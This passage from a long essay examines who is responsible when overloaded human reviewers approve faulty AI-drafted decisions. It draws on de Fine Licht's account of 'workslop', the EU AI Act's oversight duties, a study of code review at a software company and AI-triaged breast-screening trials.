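Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift to preserve their skills. If each of the ten reviewers spent one day in ten deciding claims without AI, the office could check 360 drafts a day instead of 400, though the reviewers would also decide some claims by hand. She observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. The office should therefore expect its reviewers to need more practice as its AI improves, even though practice will then look easy to cut.

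Reviewers would also need the power to return a draft unread, or to stop using the system when it works badly. People who lack this power may find unofficial ways to avoid the system. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual.

In response to Green's demand for evidence, the office could test its reviewers before making any of these changes. It could give them batches with known errors at 40 drafts a day and again at 100, and count how many errors they catch. If they miss most of the errors even at 40, lighter workloads will not be enough.

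### Why some people still check better

People perform differently under the same conditions, as Beck and colleagues' participants and the radiologists did. If these differences are stable, an office could reduce its errors by choosing its reviewers well, so the claim that replacing the person changes nothing is too strong.

But the same radiologists show how much conditions matter. When they saw a wrong AI rating, even the very experienced ones were wrong more often than right. Experience also depends partly on organisations giving people years of practice, and an office that automates all its easy cases may stop doing that.

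It is hard to identify the best reviewers, because someone who handles 100 drafts a day encounters only about two errors, and his manager does not know about the ones he misses. To compare reviewers fairly, the office would have to audit their work or plant errors in the drafts they check. It would therefore have to change how it organises checking before it could select people to do it.

Differences between people can also be useful. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Human error*, a summary of Reason's article, organisations with unusually few accidents treat human variability as something to harness. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work without this variability. One reviewer in the office may notice that the AI misreads overtime on every payslip from a particular employer. That helps the other nine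 reviewers only if he has time to follow up his suspicion and somebody to report it to.

### Where the excuses stop

A more serious worry is that the organisational account excuses everyone. If the workload explains why the reviewer approved a wrong refusal, a tight budget may explain why his manager set that workload, and an election promise may explain the budget.

Reason thought that some acts still deserve blame, and that a safe organisation needs a "just culture", in which people share an understanding of which acts those are. One way to decide is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. A reviewer who misses a payslip on his ninetieth draft of the day would pass this test, but one who had 40 drafts, spent the afternoon on his phone and signed for them all would not.

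One weakness of the test is that it excuses any fault that is common enough. If every reviewer in the office signs for drafts they have not read, each can say that the others would have done the same. Clifford would call them all guilty. A defender of the organisational account can accept that the signatures are false and still argue that the requirement has to change, because punishing some reviewers will not stop others from doing what the office in effect requires.

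Green would hold agency leaders and vendors responsible, since they decide which system to use and how. That seems right for the head of the office, who can see that 1,000 drafts a day are too many for ten people. It is less clear how much blame belongs to the ministry that fixed his budget or to the provider whose software misread the payslip. That depends partly on which of the conditions that caused the error each of them could have changed.

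## The view that responsibility follows control over the work

In *AI Workslop* (2026), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht divides responsibility for poor AI-assisted work according to what each person could have changed. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task needs, such as a fluent two-page summary of the week's appeals that never explains why the claimants appealed. The manager who receives such a summary has to read the files herself.

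De Fine Licht thinks managers are usually more responsible than workers, because they set the workloads, targets and rules. Workers are still responsible for the choices left to them, such as how carefully they check the AI's output before passing it on.

### Why bad work is weak evidence of laziness

De Fine Licht considers it unreliable to infer from workslop that the sender made little effort, as many recipients do. Shirking means holding back effort, but whether something is workslop depends on how good it is and whether AI produced it. One reviewer might generate the hollow summary in thirty seconds, while another might spend an afternoon on it and still not notice what the AI left out, because he knows little about appeals.

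Generative AI also makes care harder to recognise. Readers used to take fluent prose and the right vocabulary as signs that somebody had done the work, but AI can now produce both with almost no effort from the author. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government. An outsider cannot tell from the errors alone whether an author was careless, ran out of time or believed that a colleague had checked the text.

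Senders may not fully realise what they are doing to others. A reviewer who types "summarise these appeals" does not choose the sentences that mislead his manager. De Fine Licht compares this with the vague goals that Köbis and colleagues' participants gave to machines, though he concedes that those participants cheated deliberately.

A single bad document is weak evidence of laziness, but a pattern can be much stronger evidence. If a reviewer approves 100 drafts within ten minutes every morning, his manager doesn't need to read the drafts to know that he didn't examine them. De Fine Licht accepts that recipients can sometimes reasonably infer a lack of effort. His warning against that inference applies best to people who see only the finished work.

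### How common workslop is

In the preprint *Workslop* (2026), Liebscher, Lee and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 962 full-time desk workers in the United States. They found that 52.7% said they had sent colleagues at least some workslop, and 38% said they had received some. Recipients estimated that dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month. De Fine Licht, who seems to have used another version of the preprint, gives 52.5%, 37.6% and 3.3 hours. He adds that recipients got workslop from an average of 2.2 colleagues, roughly one in five of those they regularly worked with.

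Averaged over everyone in the survey, the lost time comes to about 1.3 hours a month, or a little under 1% of a full-time job. *The hidden cost of workslop*, from the coaching company BetterUp, reports similar shares from 1,150 workers but presents the cost more dramatically, estimating that a company with 10,000 employees loses $9 million a year. BetterUp's researchers worked on both surveys, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. The $9 million estimate also depends on workers' own guesses about how much time they lost.

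Workslop is hard to recognise, which also affects the surveys. People who send it unknowingly cannot report it, and recipients may blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing.

Liebscher and colleagues found that people were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over their use of it, or worked for organisations that encouraged it. Sending workslop was also more common where psychological safety was low, meaning people did not feel they could admit a problem without suffering for it. A follow-up article, *Why People Create AI Workslop and How to Stop It* (Hancock and Niederhoffer, 2026), describes workers who are depleted and do not feel safe asking for help. According to Business Report's *The rise of 'workslop'*, Hancock and Niederhoffer blame organisational pressure more than individual laziness.

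The survey gives this explanation only modest support. People answered it at a single point in time, so, as de Fine Licht notes, it cannot show what caused what. Respondents who admit to sending bad work also have a reason to blame their workplace. High trust in AI depends partly on the person, which fits the duty account at least as well as this one.

### What managers and workers control

Managers decide how much work each person gets, whether to reward speed or accuracy, whether staff must verify or disclose AI-assisted work, and who has to correct it when it is bad. De Fine Licht adds that managers also choose who does each task, which matters because general training in AI does not teach the subject of the work. If an office gave disability claims to a reviewer who knew only pensions, he might miss errors that a colleague who knew the subject would see at once.

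Managers also send workslop. HR Dive reports that more than half of the 1,000 US workers surveyed by Zety, which sells résumé templates, had received some from a manager or supervisor. De Fine Licht expects this to do more damage than workslop from a junior colleague. A vague instruction from the head of the office can set the whole staff working on the wrong task, while a reviewer's empty summary may waste his manager's morning.

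A worker can usually decide whether to use AI, unless his employer requires it. He can revise the output, say that AI helped produce it, and warn the recipient that he lacked the time or knowledge to check it. His manager affects how useful these choices are. A warning does little good if she ignores it, and he may stop giving them if she punishes him for the first.

### When sending it is wrong

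De Fine Licht separates whether sending workslop is wrong from whether the sender deserves blame. He judges whether it is wrong by the harm, which counts for more if it is severe or the sender could easily have avoided it, and for less if it would have happened anyway. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees produced poor memos and slide decks long before AI. Someone who would have written an equally empty memo by hand has added little harm by using AI, but a figure invented by the AI is a new problem for the reader.

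De Fine Licht also holds that the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce a benefit of the same size. In his example, a worker saves thirty minutes by sending unchecked output, and a colleague loses an hour as a result. The colleague's loss is larger than the worker's gain, so there is a case against sending the output even without this principle. The principle makes a difference when the worker saves an hour and the colleague loses fifty minutes. Sending the output would then save time overall, but de Fine Licht would still normally object, because saving oneself time is a weak reason to burden someone else.

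In his view, sending workslop is wrong when it imposes a substantial new burden that the sender could have prevented without excessive sacrifice. It is permissible when the harm is minor, when the sender could hardly have avoided it, or when preventing it would have required an unreasonable sacrifice. Colleagues can also agree to exchange rough AI drafts and improve them together.

His most controversial claim is that sending workslop is occasionally required, but only if it prevents a serious harm, no less harmful option exists, and it does not expose outsiders to grave risks. A similar case could arise in the office if a reviewer had an hour to find out which of 300 waiting claims involved an eviction that week. A rough AI-made list that colleagues would have to correct might be better than a careful one that arrived after the evictions. The colleagues would still have to work through the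 claims it left out.

Unlike colleagues, clients, patients and claimants have not agreed to receive rough work and often cannot correct it. De Fine Licht argues that a doctor close to burnout has no obligation to let AI draft her clinical notes, because of the risk to her patients. For the same reason, a team's agreement to tolerate errors in its internal drafts would not justify sending those errors to claimants.

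### When a wrong act does not deserve blame

A person deserves blame only if he had enough control to act differently and enough knowledge to see what he was doing. Time pressure and compulsory AI use can take away that control, and misleading instructions or a lack of training can take away that knowledge, as when a reviewer sincerely thinks that a hollow summary is adequate. De Fine Licht also counts low psychological safety as an excuse. An employee who cannot safely say that a deadline rules out proper checking should not have to meet the same standard as one who can.

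In this argument, a heavy workload can make sending workslop permissible, because the harm was hard to avoid, and it can also excuse someone who did wrong. If the reviewer acted permissibly, he may owe a claimant nothing, but if he wronged her with a good excuse, she still seems entitled to an apology and a correction. De Fine Licht gives no clear rule for deciding which applies to an overloaded worker. For a mistaken refusal that costs a woman her rent, "wrong but excused" seems closer to his own treatment of outsiders.

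An organisation can act without settling who deserves blame. De Fine Licht distinguishes responsibility for what someone has done from responsibility for improving what happens next. A manager may have a good excuse for last month's errors and still be the right person to change the workload because she controls it.

He therefore recommends fixing workloads and targets first, specifying what counts as adequate checking for each kind of task, and giving staff a safe way to report unreasonable demands. Punishment can make matters worse, because frightened people hide problems. Detection is also unreliable, and strict penalties may fall on the workers with the least bargaining power. He compares trivial workslop to taking office supplies home, which most employers rightly ignore.

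De Fine Licht reserves formal sanctions for serious, avoidable harm in a high-stakes setting, such as a clinic or a court, and for deliberate, repeated offloading, for example by someone who wins bonuses with work that his equally busy colleagues have to repair. In both cases, he wants the employer to deal with its own contribution to the problem first and to establish that the person has no good excuse. These conditions protect workers, but an employer with permanently tight budgets might never finish the first step, so if applied strictly they could also protect a reviewer who would be careless under any workload.

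Most of these recommendations would also suit the organisational account. The control account differs mainly in that individuals can still be blamed and the same questions apply to everyone involved, including those at the top.

### Four parties to one wrong refusal

De Fine Licht writes about managers and workers, but his reasoning extends to anyone who could have changed the work. Suppose the AI in the invented office misreads a payslip, a reviewer approves the resulting refusal, and the claimant falls behind with her rent. A manager set the quota of 100 drafts a day, the head of the office bought the system, and a provider built it.

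The reviewer is responsible for how he used his time and for what he told others. If he examined 40 drafts carefully and reported that he had not read the other 60, he did what he could. If he approved those 60 without saying he had not read them, he wronged claimants who had no say in the arrangement. How much blame he deserves depends on what would have happened if he had spoken up. He has a good excuse if the manager had disciplined the last person who returned drafts, but a poor one if she regularly asked whether the quota was realistic and he told her it was.

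The manager cannot hire anyone, but she can choose which drafts her ten reviewers read properly. If 300 of the day's 1,000 drafts are refusals, the reviewers can examine all of them and still have time for 100 approvals. She is responsible for the quota, even if she had no control over the budget.

The head of the office is responsible for accepting 1,000 drafts a day when his staff can check only 400. He is also responsible for how much he learned about the system before buying it, since he could have tried it on old claims whose correct outcomes he knew. If he asked the ministry for the 15 extra reviewers he needed and it refused, the ministry shares the responsibility, but he still chose to send out decisions that no one had read.

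The provider is responsible for faults in the system and for what it told the office about them. If the provider knew that the system misread a common type of payslip and did not tell the office, the office had less chance of catching the error. The provider did not set the quota, but it would share responsibility for it if its sales staff had promised that one person could check 100 drafts a day.

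### Whether this settles the dispute

More than one of the four could have prevented the refusal, so their shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%, and one person's failure does not clear the others. The head of the office, for example, can't excuse himself by pointing out that the reviewer had the payslip. De Fine Licht, borrowing Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, warns that organisations tend to blame the person who sent the bad work because he is the easiest to identify.

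Asking who controlled what settles some disputes, because documents can show who set the quota, who knew about the fault and what happened to staff who returned drafts. It is harder to establish whether a reviewer is conscientious. De Fine Licht also denies that workslop creates a "responsibility gap", in which a learning system behaves so unpredictably that nobody can fairly be blamed. In most cases, an identifiable person still chose to use the AI and decided whether to check its output.

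In other disputes, this view only changes what people disagree about. If the reviewer might have lost his job for returning 60 drafts, whether he had enough control depends on how much risk he should have accepted, and "excessive sacrifice" has no defined threshold. People who agree on every fact of the case could still disagree about where to set it. Clifford would probably expect him to risk more than de Fine Licht would.

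De Fine Licht says that managers can less plausibly plead ignorance when workslop and its costs are persistent and visible. But in the office, most wrong refusals go unnoticed unless claimants appeal. A head who never audits his decisions will know less than one who does, so on a simple reading of the control account he will deserve less blame. De Fine Licht mentions culpable ignorance but does not develop the idea. The control account needs a duty to find out, which would fall mainly on the people with the power to order an audit or a test.

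### How the AI Act divides the work of oversight

European law also assigns different duties to the provider, who builds a system, and the deployer, who uses it. For systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses broadly for any tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

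Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113* of the Act, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields covered from the earlier date, so an office that decides claims for public payments would probably have to comply by December 2027.

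The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. An employer could more easily claim to have met this new duty by offering a course.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. A provider can put a warning on a reviewer's screen, but it can't cut the reviewer's quota from 100 drafts to 40. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty wherever they control a cause of the bias.

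They also expect some providers to treat Article 14 as a requirement to display a notice. Awareness may not help much if it works no better than the training in Parasuraman and Manzey's review. A provider anxious to comply could instead design its system to make reviewers more suspicious. If reviewers then rejected too many correct drafts, the office and its claimants would be worse off.

### Why awareness is hard to test

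A regulator could easily check whether a provider displayed a warning about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a regulator cannot directly observe whether a reviewer is aware of the bias, and one mistaken approval cannot show that he was biased, because he may have made the error himself, for example by misreading a payslip. Psychologists usually establish automation bias through experiments covering many decisions, and recreating an office's working conditions for a court case would probably cost too much.

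In some cases, people also disagree about the right decision. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, an AI system selects three of ten female job applicants for interview and four of ten male ones. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum for fairness. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind anyone to the provider's threshold. A recruiter who accepts the list might be deferring to the machine or exercising her own judgement, and no one can tell which from the outcome alone.

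Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove the bias. An expert could examine what the overseers knew about it and look for suspiciously quick approvals in the time stamps, which the Act's record-keeping duties may help preserve. They also want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research, so that providers have to keep up with it.

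Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism is weaker for decisions with a checkable answer, because the office can plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch. They think such testing might be the best safeguard but doubt that legislators would accept the cost of requiring it for every high-risk system. A rule about the errors reviewers catch would still be easier to enforce than one about what reviewers are aware of.

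### When a human review counts

Article 50 of the Act sets a more specific test for published text. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it as AI-generated. The deployer can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

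In guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by people who know the subject. These reviewers must at least check the facts. Correcting grammar, having an editorial policy or using a second AI system as the reviewer does not count. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

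This rule gives organisations an honest alternative when they cannot check AI work. If the office used AI to write an online guide to the payment, it could have an expert check the guide or publish it labelled as AI-produced. The rule would not cover its letters to individual claimants, however, because the office does not publish them. Readers also cannot tell from the label whether anybody checked the text.

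Different transparency duties under Article 50 can fall on different companies. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a financial company whose AI avatar advises customers and also generates market commentary that nobody substantively reviews. The vendor could then be responsible for some of the duties and the financial company for others.

The more important rule for decisions about individuals is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having a person approve whatever the system produces.

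In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which automatically calculated scores that lenders used to decide whether to grant loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, Article 22 of the GDPR can apply if the final decision was decisively based on the automated result, even if a person had real authority to decide otherwise. They therefore argue that a deployer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

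The cases are clearest when nobody could have considered the file. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites a report that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The GDPR did not govern those denials, but European decisions made the same way would probably count as automated. The 600 decisions a day that the invented office sends out unread probably would too.

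Decisions that a reviewer approves after five minutes are harder to classify. When nearly all the drafts are correct, how often he agrees with the AI is weak evidence of whether he decided for himself. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. To show that its reviewers did, the office would need evidence of how they worked, such as how long they had each payslip open and whether they stopped drafts that the office already knew to be wrong.

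## Whether human reviewers can keep up

The invented office would need 200 hours of reviewers' time a day to read every draft properly, but it has only 80. Organisations this short of reviewers' time rarely let outsiders see what happens as a result, but one software company did.

### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company emailed its engineers a goal. Within twelve months, they were to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared version.

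*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat the gains they found as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The study used staggered difference-in-differences because the early users of AI had been far more productive to begin with, which would have made a direct comparison with non-users misleading. The method takes the change in a developer's output after she starts using AI and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If her output rises by 30% and theirs by 10%, the method attributes roughly the remaining 20 points to AI. Developers started in different months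 (hence "staggered"), which helps to separate the effect of the tools from company-wide events such as the email. The method assumes that without AI her output would have changed in step with her colleagues'. Nobody can prove that, but developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted the tools, which supports it.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level in the researchers' preferred estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter versions of the method gave smaller estimates of the average gain, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

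### Who checked the extra code

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewed them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with a human-written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

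The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed at about half. But people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests overall, so these silent approvals grew from about 56% of human reviews to about 70%.

These percentages are shares of a total that more than tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310. Assuming the percentages start from the same months, people commented on about 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310, so the number of substantive reviews rose. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

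A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code and had nothing to add, while one who types "looks good" counts as having given a substantive review.

Close review also stayed slow. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of closely reviewed pull requests took more than about 63 hours from first draft to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell because the company sent fewer changes through close review. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI tools review and approve some changes automatically.

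The company-wide figures show that human review thinned as volume grew, but they are simple before-and-after comparisons. The researchers used the difference-in-differences method for developers' output, but for review they had no similar company without the target to compare this one with.

### Quality after the change

He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to undo or repair more of what they merged, as they should have if lax review had let many more defects through. Reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem simply to have been busier. After the researchers accounted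 for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, well within what chance would produce.

This result is serious evidence against the expectation that quality would collapse. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, or people who approved work without commenting may still have read it. Many of the lost comments may also have concerned style and never prevented many defects.

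However, developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. A security hole or a design that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble, and the study ended in April 2026. The company applied the AI label itself and may have used AI for safer changes. The share of reverts also shrinks when developers merge many more changes of every kind. Reverts per developer grew by 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer grew by 1.8 times.

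The growth in bug fixes, by 2.6 times per developer, is more troubling. The researchers could not see the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were repairing old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out a gradual decline.

In the office, a flat rate of successful appeals would be just as hard to interpret.

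### Careless reviewers or too much to review

Under the duty account, a developer who approves a change vouches for it, so a steady revert rate does not excuse careless approval. In Clifford's example, a shipowner who sends out a ship without checking that it is sound is guilty even if it returns safely. Half of all pull requests were already approved without comment before the target, so the new workload cannot have created the habit. Three commented reviews a month also seems well short of what a software engineer could manage if they took reviewing seriously.

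The organisational account explains the change since then more easily. The company set a target for merged code but none for review, then doubled each reviewer's load. Comments per reviewer stayed level, as we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and the extra work had to go through without it. The company also chose to let some changes skip human review entirely, so no reviewer neglected a duty by not reading them.

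The number of comments may have stayed level because reviewers couldn't write more, or because they were in the habit of writing about that many. The company could test this by comparing reviewers whose workloads grew by different amounts over the same months. If reviewers with little extra work also began approving more changes without comment, workload would be a poor explanation. Both explanations assume that something went wrong, which the flat revert rate puts in doubt. If the changes that lost human review were low-risk, leaving them to software may not have been over-reliance.

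### Reviewers elsewhere

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 61% received no review, and people working without AI reviewed only 10% of the rest.

Much of that reflects differences between the projects, though. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 71% of the AI-written ones got a review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A manager who counts human comments as evidence of oversight would count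 those instructions too.

Developers appear to be wary of AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they described much the same range of checks for both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference at their company.

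*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs over twelve years. Each radiologist's workload doubled, but the speed of diagnosis stayed stable. However, the radiologists may have had time to spare at the start, and stable speed does not guarantee stable accuracy. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in its first year. That share later fell, which could mean either that they had learned when to trust the AI or that they had stopped questioning it.

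Human reviewers can remove most errors when they have a good way to know what is right. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who checks a note of her own appointment knows what the patient said. Even so, reviewers may find omissions particularly hard to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

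### Reading 400 carefully or 1,000 quickly

The office still has to choose whether to use its 80 hours to read a random 400 drafts carefully or all 1,000 hurriedly. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors instead of all of them. On average, the 400 drafts contain 8 of the day's 20 errors, so careful reading catches 6.4. Hurried reading is better if it catches more than 6.4 of the 20, or 32%, compared with 40% if careful reviewers caught every error.

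A hurried reader has 40% of the careful reader's time, and a 32% success rate would be 40% of the careful reader's. Hurried reading therefore finds more errors for the time spent if the first minutes of a review find more than the later ones do. That is plausible for a reviewer who starts with the income figure, where most mistakes might be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this pattern in an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company accounts. It caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine, so a third of the lookups found nearly half the errors. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it only illustrates how spreading effort thinly can find more errors.

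The result could reverse if it takes four minutes to open a file and find the payslip, because a hurried reviewer would then have 48 seconds left for checking and a careful one would have eight minutes. It could also reverse if hurried reviewers stop checking and approve whatever has a green tick, as Romanchuk and Bondar predict. Hurried reviewers who caught only 5% of errors would stop one wrong decision a day.

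The office can't settle this by counting the errors its reviewers report. At the threshold, both methods would report the same 6.4 errors, and the other 13.6 would go undetected. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase with volume.

The choice changes if the office can tell which drafts are riskier and gives those to its careful readers. Signs of risk might include a new type of payslip, a household with several incomes or a scan that is hard to read.

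| How the office chooses 400 drafts | Errors among the 400 | Errors caught at 80% | Hurried reading of all 1,000 must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8 of 20 | 6.4 | more than 32% |
| With a fairly good guide to risk | 12 of 20 | 9.6 | more than 48% |
| With a very good guide to risk | 16 of 20 | 12.8 | more than 64% |

The office can also choose which drafts to check by how much harm an error would do. Suppose again that 300 of the drafts are refusals, and that 2% of them are wrong, the same rate as among the approvals. Reviewers who carefully read all 300 refusals and 100 random approvals will still catch 6.4 errors a day, but 4.8 of those will be wrong refusals, compared with 1.9 if they had chosen all 400 drafts at random. Reviewers who hurry through every draft could match 4.8 only by catching 80% of wrong refusals, the same rate as reviewers who spend two and a half times as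 long on each draft. Checking refusals first will let more wrong approvals through, and the office has to judge whether overpaying some claimants is the lesser harm.

### A trial of sorting by risk

The best test of this idea comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to a system in which AI first scored the risk. Low- and intermediate-risk mammograms then went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports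 that reading work fell by 44.2%.

The researchers measured what screening had missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference is too small to show that the AI group did better, but the result met the trial's test for being no more than 20% worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

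This is much stronger evidence than an unchanged revert rate, since the researchers assigned women at random and waited for the missed cancers to appear. The trial does not directly support leaving 600 drafts unread, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting.

With sorting, reviewers never see errors that the guide to risk cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI checks on SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. In one version, the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect. Reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions down to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 27. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI had flagged, the numbers fell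 to 17 without the added review and 24 with it. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that the office should still read some safe-looking drafts carefully.

### Changing how people review

If reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, a wrong AI answer should influence them less. In another Swedish screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement detected cancer better than two radiologists alone.

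The evidence is less clear on whether reviewers should see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which both orders improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources. The office could probably spare the extra time only for refusals or unusually difficult claims.

A less demanding variant is to hide the AI's answer only when the system is unsure of it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time on their own, 53% with the AI's prediction and 62% when the system withheld its uncertain predictions. But withholding them also made clinicians miss more conditions that were present. Office reviewers might take a missing recommendation to mean there is nothing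 to find, so the screen should show why it is missing.

**Smaller pieces.** At He and colleagues' company, the typical AI-labelled pull request changed 66 lines of code after the target, compared with 41 for the others. The practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they paid particular attention to the size of AI-written changes. Neither study tested whether splitting a large change into smaller ones helps reviewers find more errors. The office's drafts are already short, but the office could show each fact beside its source document, so that a reviewer can check one income figure against one payslip. The reviewer would still need to read the whole letter to notice a wrong conclusion drawn from two correct facts.

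The office could plant errors to test whether its hurried readers catch more than 32%, the rate needed to beat careful reading of a random 400 drafts. It could add ten deliberately wrong drafts a day for ten working days. If the reviewers caught 45 of the 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 35% and 55%, which is above the threshold. If they caught 38, the range would be about 28% to 48%, which includes 32%, so the office would need a longer test. The 80% detection rate for careful readers is only an assumption and needs the same test.

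Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. All seven errors that no system caught were deleted passages. An office that plants only misspelt names and wrong totals will learn little about whether its reviewers notice omissions, such as a letter that leaves out a claimant's second child.

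**Limits per reviewer.** In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or concentrating on borderline cases. The study gathered design ideas in four workshops and did not measure how many errors a limit per reviewer would prevent.

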